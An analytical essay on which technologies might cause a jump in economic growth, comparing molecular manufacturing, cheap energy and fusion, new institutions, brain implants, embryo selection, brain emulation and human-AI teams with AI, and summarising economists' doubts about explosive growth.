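Self-copying plants clearly have a loop, because a new plant can do everything the old one did, but the loop needs people. Suppose that a plant copies itself every six months and needs ten people to supply, direct and repair it and to put its products to use. One plant becomes a million in ten years. Four years later there are 268 million plants employing 2.7 billion people, which is most of the world's workforce, and too few workers are left to staff the next doubling. Cutting the crew from ten people to one delays the shortage by only twenty months. For the doubling to continue, the crew per plant has to halve every six months, so machines must take over the work as fast as the plants multiply.

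Yeast already has a loop like this, since a cell can divide within a couple of hours. But no brewery has grown at that rate, because beer also requires tanks, hops, brewers and customers.

A supporter of nanotechnology could fairly reply that the number of designers need not grow with the number of plants, since every plant in the world can use one team's design. Cheap goods could therefore spread extremely fast. But the hundredth copy of the same chair is worth very little to its owner. For the value of output to keep doubling, people would have to invent new things for the plants to make, test them and find uses for them.

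If the plants need no people at all, then software is doing the designing, directing and repairing, which is machine labour. Output could then grow with capital alone, as in economists' AK model, and molecular manufacturing would be a fast way to build the equipment. Some enthusiasts always imagined machine labour and molecular manufacturing together. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* says that in the original vision, assemblers would build a car or a spacecraft without human aid. IEET's *Next Big Thing* reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected "a powerful blend of machines, robotics, and supercomputer intelligence" to drive the next industrial revolution.

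If people still have to do most of the work, molecular manufacturing would therefore bring a large one-time increase in output rather than lasting faster growth. If they don't, it could contribute to a jump in growth, but AI would have removed the main obstacle, the need for human labor.

### Eighteen atoms at a time

The most advanced laboratory result as of 2026 is a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues made it at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and reported it in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). The company's co-authors on the paper include Freitas and Merkle.

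Their instrument is an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. Instead of a sharp tip moving over a flat surface, a flat silicon chip moves over upright molecules, each of which serves both as the tip and as a tool carrying two carbon atoms. The researchers remove the iodine atom that caps the tool and lower the chip towards it, 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip away, the carbon usually stays on it. They then repeat the process with a fresh tool molecule.

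In this way they arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They also attached carbon pairs to pairs already in place, making chains of four atoms. Success rates ran from 84 to 97 percent, depending on the step. The rate for a single isolated pair was 93 percent, so nine attempts in a row would all succeed about half the time. A product with thousands of atoms would need far better rates or a reliable way to correct mistakes.

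The same company has also learned to remove atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes an initial tool that left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers redesigned it, chiefly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. They used it to carve structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence. They could also pick up the loose silicon atoms that sometimes remained on the surface, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

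These are real advances in chemistry, but they are very far from manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A million tools, each placing a million atoms a second, would need about 1,600 years to assemble it. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) therefore looks to machines working in parallel for speed. It envisages a series of ever smaller assemblers, ending with huge numbers of nanoscale machines built atom by atom by earlier machines, and it warns of serious problems with power and control. In the Ottawa experiments, nothing copies itself. Chemists make the tool molecules by conventional synthesis, and people built the microscope.

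### Hall's argument that information goes first

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has written about nanotechnology, thinks history gives a reason to expect faster physical production anyway. He argues in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that growth modes come from feedback loops and that each has arrived in two stages, first a change in how people handle information and then a change in how they make things. Tally marks and cave pictures came before farming, and printing and science came before industry. Like Hanson, he notes that scientific publishing grew at the later industrial pace long before the world economy did.

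Hall says that computers and the internet are the present equivalent, and that various measures of them double about every year. If physical production catches up again, world output will grow by 70 to 100 percent a year. He expects the transition to take about a decade, probably in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

Hall gets a similar figure from Hanson's factors of 250 for farming and 60 for industry. If each factor is about a quarter of the previous one, the next is 15, which shortens a 15-year doubling time to one year. He prefers shrinking factors because a series of equal jumps would lead to infinite growth in a finite time.

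Neither calculation is strong evidence. Hall admits that nobody can measure how fast proto-writing grew, so only one transition supports his claim that information sets the pace for production. Many different series begin with 250 and 60, so those two numbers don't determine the next one. The delay is also uncertain. Europeans had been printing books for about three centuries when the Industrial Revolution began, so the pattern also fits a much later date than Hall's.

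His proposal does well on both reach and loops because it includes much more than nanotechnology. He expects information technology to extend to "most physical and intellectual work" and describes the new loop as minds making minds. Such a jump would come largely from AI, and molecular manufacturing would be one way for AI to affect physical goods.

### What people would do with very cheap energy

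Energy is a small share of spending, but almost everything people make or move requires some. Vernon and Dourado (2022) argue in *Energy Superabundance* that cheap energy would benefit people more by making possible activities that are now uneconomical than by lowering their bills. These activities would often use energy in place of something scarcer.

Cheap energy could make energy-intensive production methods competitive. Mining and processing a tonne of limestone for concrete takes about 0.01 megawatt-hours, whereas one startup's method of making it from seawater takes 2.5. At around $30 per megawatt-hour, the seawater method could compete. Below $20, companies could make the raw materials for plastics out of air and water. Builders could also fuse desert sand into grains rough enough for concrete, though doing this for the whole world would take a third of the energy people now use. Where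 electricity is nearly free, houses need no insulation, which saves labour and materials.

Travel might change even more. People in very different societies spend about 1.1 hours a day travelling, so they have used faster transport mainly to go further. Vernon and Dourado expect that if energy becomes cheap enough to power very fast vehicles, jobs hundreds of miles away will be minutes from home, and new cities will grow in places that now lack water.

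They call energy superabundant when people use an average of 40 kilowatts each. In 2019 the average was 9.2 kilowatts in the United States and 2.4 worldwide. Raising the world average to 40 would take about 17 times as much energy.

Drawing on a review of earlier research, Vernon and Dourado calculate that doubling the supply of energy would lower its price by 70 percent. Total spending on energy would then fall by 40 percent, because twice the quantity would sell at less than a third of the price. If supply grew seventeenfold, the price would have to fall below 1 percent of today's. On these figures, energy would shrink as a share of the economy as it got cheaper, much as farming did. Vernon and Dourado caution that demand probably responds more strongly to price over very long periods, as it did in the nineteenth century, and rising incomes would also increase demand. They also accept that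 each extra unit of energy goes to a less valuable use than the last.

Cheaper energy would lower the cost of many goods, but only modestly. Coal, for example, makes up only about a sixth of the cost of steel, so cheap energy is unlikely to make steel dramatically cheaper.

Energy does have a feedback loop, since it takes energy to build power stations and solar panels. The early steam engines that drained coal mines ran on coal. But the loop fades if energy is a small part of the cost of producing more energy. If it is 10 percent of that cost, a 10 percent fall in the price of energy makes new energy 1 percent cheaper, which saves another 0.1 percent, and each further saving is a tenth of the last. Self-copying factories differ because each round of copying is as large as the one before, for as long as somebody can run them.

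### Fusion in 2026

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, is a long-standing hope for abundant energy. Only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it delivered to the fuel. Its first success, in 2022, yielded 3.15 megajoules, but the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Its best shot, in April 2025, yielded 8.6 megajoules. Harvard's Belfer Center estimates that converting this to electricity would return about an eightieth of the electricity used, and says that the laboratory fires twice a day at best. A power station of this type would have to fire 10 to 20 times a second, according to *Too cheap to meter?* by Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026).

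Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, uses magnets instead of lasers to confine the fuel. In August, the company's article *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) said that its SPARC machine would start operating "in coming months". The company was still building it in late November, according to *Fusion's 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Fusion startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. According to TechSpot, Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects commercial reactors only around mid-century.

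Even then, fusion may not be cheap. Böhnlein and colleagues combined cost data from 56 earlier publications and found that mature fusion plants would produce electricity for an average of $110 to $144 per megawatt-hour in 2018 prices, depending on the type of reactor. That is roughly four to seven times the electricity prices at which Vernon and Dourado's synthetic limestone and plastics become competitive. This estimate assumes that costs fall by more than 30 percent each time the number of plants doubles, whereas the cost of conventional nuclear plants has typically fallen by 2 to 15 percent and sometimes risen. Tang, Noll and colleagues expect fusion costs to fall slowly and conclude in *Nuclear energy* that the leading designs are unlikely to become competitive.

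Solar power is a stronger candidate for very cheap energy. According to TechSpot, panels cost $6 a watt in 2000 and 12 cents in 2026, already below the 20 cents that Vernon and Dourado thought possible by 2030. World economic growth did not speed up as prices fell fiftyfold. This is only weak evidence against cheap energy causing a growth jump, because panels are one part of the cost of reliable electricity and solar supplied little of the world's energy for most of that time.

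### A society that tries harder to innovate

Leading explanations of the Industrial Revolution usually emphasise causes other than new machines, such as coal and colonies, British laws that favoured enterprise, wages high enough to make machines worth buying, or a change in culture. Hanson attributes it mostly to new ways for experts to communicate. If the last growth jump came from social change, the next one might too.

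Supporters of the case for new institutions think that modern societies put surprisingly little effort into long-term innovation. Markets reward inventions that a company can sell soon, so a more convenient way to book taxis may earn a fortune while basic research on the brain earns its discoverers very little. Voters and governments also have other aims, which they seldom sacrifice for faster technical progress. A new system of government, or a culture that valued discovery much more, could direct far more talent and money to it. Growth might then speed up across many technologies at once, and the cause would be the new institutions rather than any one technology.

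A change in institutions would certainly have wide effects, since laws and customs affect every kind of work. Existing institutions may also be holding back the other candidates. Vernon and Dourado blame environmental reviews and licensing for delaying new energy and transport projects. Drexler says that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade because people misread his book.

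The proposal is hard to test, however. If any social change that greatly increases innovation counts, almost any future acceleration could be taken as support for it. Even sympathetic writers struggle to name a specific reform that would increase innovation that much, and current trends do not seem to lead towards one.

It is also unclear what would make the improvement repeat. If a new system raised the share of workers doing research from 1 percent to 10 percent, discoveries might come up to ten times as fast, at least until the easier ones ran out. A second tenfold increase would require the entire workforce to do research. Reforms could also make each researcher more productive, and better research might suggest further reforms, but people would have to agree on each one and learn to work with it. Training a new generation of scientists takes about twenty years, so a doubling time of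 months is very hard to imagine.

Eighteenth-century institutions could draw on a great deal of unused talent, since most people farmed and few had much schooling. Extra output no longer increases the number of potential inventors as it did then, but billions of people still have no realistic chance of becoming researchers. Giving them that chance could support decades of faster growth, until most people with the ability and inclination to do research were already doing it.

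## The case for enhanced or emulated human minds

Better schools and institutions can only develop the abilities people already have. If biologists or engineers could raise those abilities, or copy the minds of the most able people, the supply of good researchers could keep growing even after everyone suited to research was already doing it. Such a change would also affect every sector of the economy.

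The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). A computer might become superhumanly intelligent on its own, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might work so closely with computers that the combination would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

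Vinge called the routes that start from people intelligence amplification. He thought they were probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Most of the projects he suggested were fairly ordinary, such as better software for group work and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that Vinge left out brain emulation, also called uploading.

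The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the routes to converge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would merge with nonbiological intelligence, partly through microscopic robots that travel through the brain's blood vessels and connect its neurons to computers. The nonbiological part of each mind would improve exponentially while the biological part stayed much the same, so machines would eventually do nearly all of a person's thinking. Bostrom describes Kurzweil's singularity, due around 2045, as steadily accelerating progress rather than Vinge's overnight change. Bostrom objects that Kurzweil's trends come from fast-moving fields such as computing, while economic growth, which weights each technology by its importance, has been far slower.

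Kurzweil's forecast that human minds will merge with machines is hard to separate from the case for AI. If the machine part of a merged mind supplies almost all the improvement, AI causes the growth, and the merger mainly affects who benefits.

### Brain implants and the speed of thought

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, uses a robot to insert fine threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The user imagines moving a hand, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which movements. Neuralink's long-term aim is for human and artificial intelligence to become one. Silicon Valley calls that moment the Merge, according to Vance in *The Merge*.

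So far, implants mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Before surgeons implanted four sets of electrodes in 2023, he could communicate at only six or seven words a minute, through an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse. He has since used the implant at home for two years without researchers present, speaking with 99 percent accuracy and working full time, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026).

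Brain implants now let people control a cursor about as well as they could by hand. Researchers measure this control in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink's first user reached 8 bits per second, according to Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025). Another user passed 10 within a week of starting, while a healthy person with a mouse reaches 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

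Using brain implants to speed people up much further may be difficult because people make choices slowly. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses deliver about a billion bits per second, but behaviour expresses only about 10. The second figure counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, argues that more electrodes will make implants more accurate without making people much quicker at deciding what to do next. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that an implant with a huge number of channels might convey language about as fast as a phone call does.

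This limit is not certain. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. The measurements also come from people using ordinary bodies, so Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans could exist inside the brain. In *Think Fast*, the company Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its device, using its own benchmark. That figure is the equipment's rate and doesn't show that anyone could decide what to say twenty times as fast.

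Even a perfect implant would make most workers only somewhat more productive. If an office worker spends a quarter of the day typing and clicking, an implant that reduced that time to zero would let her do a third more work. Sending information into the brain might help more if it could replace years of training, but Jiang doubts this would work for physical skills. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so another person could not simply receive a copy of it. He leaves open whether an implant could deliver purely factual knowledge.

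Very few people have implanted brain-computer interfaces. Long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 involved 67 people, while a review with broader criteria counted 214, according to *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when US regulators let it begin a larger trial that could support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In March 2026, China approved an implant for people with spinal cord injuries, according to the website Live in the Future.

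### Choosing and editing genes

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and combine the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into a score that predicts a trait. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by choosing the embryo with the highest score.

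| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would only double the gain, because exceptional embryos are rare.

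Larger gains would require repeated selection. If scientists could turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, they could create a new set of embryos without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any population psychologists have tested, so they are much less reliable than the figures for a single round.

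Later research suggests the gain is considerably smaller with the predictors available so far. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that embryo selection would then have raised IQ by about 2.5 points on average. In 2022, Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to produce a score that explained 12 to 16 percent of the variation in years of schooling. But only about half of the score's association with schooling came from direct effects of a person's own genes. The rest reflected things like family background, which doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home. In 2024 the Guardian reported that the startup Heliospect was telling customers to expect a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. Nobody will be able to check the company's own estimate against the children's adult abilities for many years.

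Suppose the 2014 figure is right, and every baby born worldwide from 2027 gains 11.5 IQ points. The first of them would start work around 2050, and the last workers born before the change would retire in the 2090s. If each point makes a worker 1 percent more productive, output would end up about 12 percent higher than otherwise, which would add a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth over those decades. Even if each point raised productivity by 5 percent, annual growth would rise by only about one percentage point.

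The effect on research could be much larger, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 80 would. Having more than nine times as many people at that level could speed up discovery a good deal, though most of them would not become scientists. The increase would happen only once unless parents kept selecting.

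The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, agrees that inherited changes are slow, and expects their gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He hopes for faster progress from adults who edit their own genes, grow new brain cells and use their gains to design further improvements. Only a small fraction of them would need to understand the details, because the rest could use software tools, much as most people use computers without knowing how to program them.

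Pearce also notes that the changes in this plan could have side effects and would be slow to test. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better, but they also seem to feel more pain. A person who copied the change might add another gene to reduce the pain, which could have side effects of its own. Proper trials would take decades, because people live so long, and he doubts that ethics committees would approve them. People could experiment on themselves without permission, but they would still have to wait to find out whether a change had worked, which would limit the speed of the feedback loop.

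Pearce accepts that software is fast, easy to test and "copyable without limit". He expects people to use AI to improve themselves and eventually to merge with it. He puts people at the centre partly because he thinks that digital computers are not conscious and that full superintelligence requires consciousness. A lack of consciousness would matter for economic growth only if it prevented computers from doing some kinds of work. An unconscious machine that designed better batteries would raise output as much as a conscious one.

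### Copying a brain

Emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Bostrom describes three steps. First, technicians preserve a brain in a glass-like state, slice it and scan the slices with powerful microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and adds a model of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a supercomputer runs the whole network. If it works, the emulation has the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned.

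Hanson favoured emulation in 2008 because it would not require anyone to understand the mind. In IEEE Spectrum, he considered other approaches, including a general theory of intelligence and Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that its makers had been entering largely by hand for 23 years. He found them interesting but unlikely to succeed soon. Scanners and computers were improving steadily, and he expected them to be good enough for emulation in a few decades. He expected good models of neurons to take longer, but saw no reason why the remaining types of neuron should be harder to model than those researchers had already modelled.

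In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson also says he expects human-level AI to be at least a century away. The AI boom of the time looked to him much like earlier ones. He describes intelligence as mostly a large collection of specialised tools, which suggests that programmers would have to build them bit by bit. On this view, copying a brain is attractive because the brain already contains all the tools.

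Tom West, a reader commenting on an Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, objected that he could not imagine anyone copying a brain without a vastly better understanding of every component. If he is right, engineers might use that understanding to build a different kind of AI before they finished the first emulation. Bostrom thinks better scans and more computing power would reduce the understanding required, because scientists could reproduce details without knowing which of them matter.

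The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but researchers still cannot simulate everything the animal does. The map doesn't record how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals alter it. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

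Simulations can be much larger than maps because they need not copy any particular animal. Hanson's 2008 article mentions a 2004 simulation by a Stockholm team, with 8 million neurons and 4 billion connections. In late 2025 a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The simulated neurons were far more realistic than the 2004 simulation's, but the team worked from general data about mouse brains, so it did not reproduce any particular mouse's mind. Other groups have simulated billions of cruder neurons.

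Conventional AI is now far ahead of emulation. Language models already write software, answer customers and help with research, while no emulation of any animal does paid work. Hanson expected emulation to come first, but that is now unlikely. He sensibly wanted to avoid having to understand the mind, but developers found another way to avoid it. They trained models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models imitate what people produce without copying their brains.

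### How the routes compare with AI

Four factors matter most for growth: how quickly the number of minds can double, how much each additional mind costs, how far ability can rise, and whether each gain helps produce the next.

| Route | Time to double the supply | Cost of another mind | Possible rise in ability | Do gains compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | Adds no minds | Does not apply | Little beyond healthy people so far | Slowly, through surgery and new devices |
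| Embryo selection | Adds no minds | Does not apply | A few IQ points with recent predictors, perhaps far more with repeated rounds | Once every 20 to 30 years |
| Editing adults' genes | Adds no minds | Does not apply | Unknown | Slowly, because each change needs testing |
| Brain emulation | As fast as the supply of computers | Thousands of dollars or less, by Hanson's guess | The best human minds, running faster | Yes |
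| Conventional AI | As fast as the supply of computers | The cost of running it | No known limit at human level | Yes |

Implants and better genes make people more capable but do not create more of them. Raising and educating another worker in a rich country still takes about two decades and costs several hundred thousand dollars. By contrast, Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that the first emulated mind might cost many billions, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers could also train a few emulations intensively and copy only the best.

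Software improvements could spread far faster than genetic ones. If scientists discover a useful genetic change in January 2027, the first babies to benefit will be born late that year and start work between about 2047 and 2057. Repeated selection in the laboratory could produce a better embryo sooner, but that embryo would still have to become an adult. A software improvement discovered at the same time could be in use around the world within hours. Bostrom estimates that copying an emulated mind would take minutes or hours. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one emulated mind would become about a million in 20 hours.

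The million copies would need a million times as much computing power as one. If the number of suitable computers doubled every two years, the population of software minds could grow nearly 6,000-fold in 25 years, while the genetic route would produce one new generation. Whether output would keep pace depends on how quickly factories can build everything else the copies need.

Conventional AI may be able to reach higher levels of ability than emulations can. Bostrom thinks emulations might run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain, but Vinge doubted that speed alone would give a mind deeper insight. He used the example of a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand subjective years. An emulated scientist would gain much more from speed than the dog, since human scientists do make discoveries if they have enough time. Engineers could probably improve emulations too, though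 they might find it hard to alter a copied brain they do not understand.

An emulated mind would have abilities as broad as a person's, so it would be more likely than conventional AI to take over Hanson's plateau of similar jobs all at once.

### Is an emulation an AI?

Much of the disagreement about emulation is over whether to call it AI. An emulation is software that does human work, and anyone with enough computers can copy it, so it would speed up growth in the same way as any other AI that could replace workers. Hanson counts it as a kind of AI. Someone who reserves the term for minds engineers design would call emulation a rival to AI, but would expect the same economy to follow.

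In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that even the practical differences are smaller than Hanson thinks. Employers would copy only a few carefully chosen people, and Caplan expects them to choose humble, obedient workaholics. A workforce of such copies would behave much like ordinary AI. Caplan also thinks emulation is astronomically unlikely. He would be amazed if it even doubled the world's growth rate, but his reasons, such as planning laws and scarce natural resources, also apply to other machine workers.

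The case for enhanced or emulated human minds is stronger if emulation does not count as AI, because emulation is the only one of these methods that could plausibly cause a growth jump, though it is now far behind AI. If emulation does count as AI, the remaining candidates are implants and better genes, and neither can multiply the number of workers.

### People who work with AI

Supporters of the human route can reply that it is already succeeding. Vinge thought intelligence amplification was happening all the time without people noticing, and wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. A programmer who directs several AI agents in 2026 fits his description far better than someone with electrodes in the brain. The programmer needs no surgery and can switch to a better model the day it comes out.

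How much such a combination can add to growth depends on how much of the person's time it takes. If she must spend six minutes checking each hour of an agent's work, she can supervise at most ten agents. To supervise a hundred, she must check each hour of work in 36 seconds. Output per person can keep multiplying only if each agent takes less and less of her time, and agents that need so little supervision are close to replacing her.

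Chess went through this change after Vinge proposed his mixed tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust which program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Most work is less clearly defined than chess, and customers may want a person involved for reasons other than skill, so human judgement could remain useful there for much longer. People with AI assistants may therefore account for much of any early rise in growth, even if AI that works alone is what could keep growth rising.

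## The case that no technology will cause a jump soon

Many economists doubt that AI, nanotechnology or any other candidate will speed up growth within the next few decades. Their doubts are mostly about how much, and how quickly, a capable technology changes the output of the whole economy. Few of them think that technology is about to stagnate, and some expect AI to become extremely capable.

### A century and a half at 2 percent

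Income per person in the United States has grown at an unusually steady rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to the economist Charles Jones in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article on AI and the economy. During that time Americans adopted electric motors, cars, telephones, antibiotics, computers and the internet, but none of these permanently raised the growth rate. Even Davidson, who thinks AI might cause explosive growth, accepts that growth per person in the leading economies has not sped up since 1900.

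The spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, according to Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), but the gain did not last. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that growth in US output per hour of work averaged 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged only 1.6 percent since. Smartphones became common during the slower period.

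Sceptics conclude that new technologies mostly keep growth going. Each can add only a limited amount, and growth would slow if no others followed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how US private business would have fared if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. It would have lost almost all its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Automation has therefore been essential to growth for seventy years without making it any faster. AI could take over a great deal of work and still do no more than keep income growing at 2 percent.

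*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) estimates, by analogy with earlier technological revolutions, that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. That would be a large gain by the standards of recent decades, but a growth jump requires about 27 points.

Other trends may also offset part of any gain. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, written before the current AI boom, the economist Robert Gordon lists four headwinds: demography, stagnating education, inequality and government debt. The first two affect output directly, because retirement reduces the hours people work and workers' skills improve more slowly once schooling stops rising. Inequality matters in his account mainly because it leaves most people with a smaller share of growth.

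The historical jumps also look less encouraging when measured in percentage points. If growth under farming was 0.1 percent a year, it has since risen thirtyfold, and if it was 0.01 percent, it has risen three-hundredfold. Either way, it rose by about three percentage points. Hanson's forecasts depend on the ratio, which is very sensitive to how slowly ancient economies grew. The increase in percentage points is hardly affected by the ancient growth rate, but nobody has shown that it predicts future growth better than the ratio does.

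### Why 3 percent is already hard

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that people underestimate how hard it is to sustain even ordinary growth. At 3.5 percent a year, the world economy would be about 30 times larger in a century. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that the world lacks the resources to make 30 times as much of what it makes now, so people would have to produce very different things in very different ways. Hammond calls maintaining 3 percent growth a "herculean task" and thinks the difficulty should make anyone doubt forecasts of much faster growth.

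This argument is weaker than it sounds. Growth is hard partly because there are too few people to do the work, and those who expect explosive growth think AI would remove that shortage. The difficulty of growing without such AI therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to grow with it.

Hammond objects more specifically that explosive growth follows almost by assumption in the growth models. Once AI workers count as a kind of capital, more output pays for more workers, who produce more output. He expects diminishing returns to reappear elsewhere, including in research. He imagines a pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows, because it can spend more on improving how it makes pizza. Eventually its customers have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and what the pizzeria has learned may be of little use for making those. Increasing returns in each business therefore need not add up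 to increasing returns for the whole economy.

He also thinks people can only consume so much. Jay Leno, the television host, has a huge car collection, but he has only 24 hours a day and wants to spend some of that time with friends. Hammond considers such a collection closer to savings than to consumption.

But very few people are as rich as Leno. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude. Raising living standards this way would require no new technology if resources were plentiful enough. Limits on consumption might therefore end a boom without preventing it from starting.

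Hammond's own forecast draws on the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If a productivity index rises by two points a year, growth is 2 percent when the index is at 100 but 1 percent when it reaches 200. The yearly amount rarely changes. Philippon finds one change in the United States in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had come into wide use. For Britain between 1600 and 1914 he finds two, in the late 1600s and around 1830.

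Hammond expects AI to increase the yearly amount again. Growth would speed up, perhaps dramatically, as industries adopted AI at different times, and then settle down. He struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30 percent.

### An ability that belongs to the whole economy

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks much of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" in two senses. It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, or it can mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Building a skyscraper or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes mines, machine tools, power stations and thousands of specialists, as well as cognitive ability. Vinding therefore thinks that the ability to achieve goals lies mostly in the economy as a whole, and that AI better than any person at every mental task would remove only one of many bottlenecks.

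Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet people can do vastly more. Vinding attributes this to better tools and accumulated culture. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, and engineers now use them to design almost everything. He argues that if human thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have risen as machines took over more of it. Instead, world growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s.

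Vinding adds that some important technologies have little room for improvement. Electric motors and power lines, for example, are often around 90 percent efficient. To get more out of such technologies, people have to build more of them, which takes energy and materials.

He considers each of these observations only weak evidence, and some are weaker than others. Slower population growth explains much of the fall in world growth since the 1960s. Many technologies are also far from their physical limits. When it is 10 degrees Celsius colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food.

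His main point is more convincing, at least about software. If an AI designs a better chip factory, somebody still has to build it. If robots could also build it, machines would supply much of the wider economy's ability as well as the thinking, and Vinding's distinction would matter less.

### Moll and Imas on the next 15 years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much of what AI enthusiasts believe. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They also grant that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. A slightly extended version of the model they teach undergraduates can produce explosive growth, because automation replaces labour with capital and so removes the shortage of workers.

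They nevertheless think that growth above 10 percent in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and say that even this would be massive. They take no position on the economy in 2080 or 2100. Moll has also bet money on a similar claim, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

They recommend that people first ask how much richer they expect the world to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate this implies.

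| Growth each year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.6 times today's | 2.4 times |
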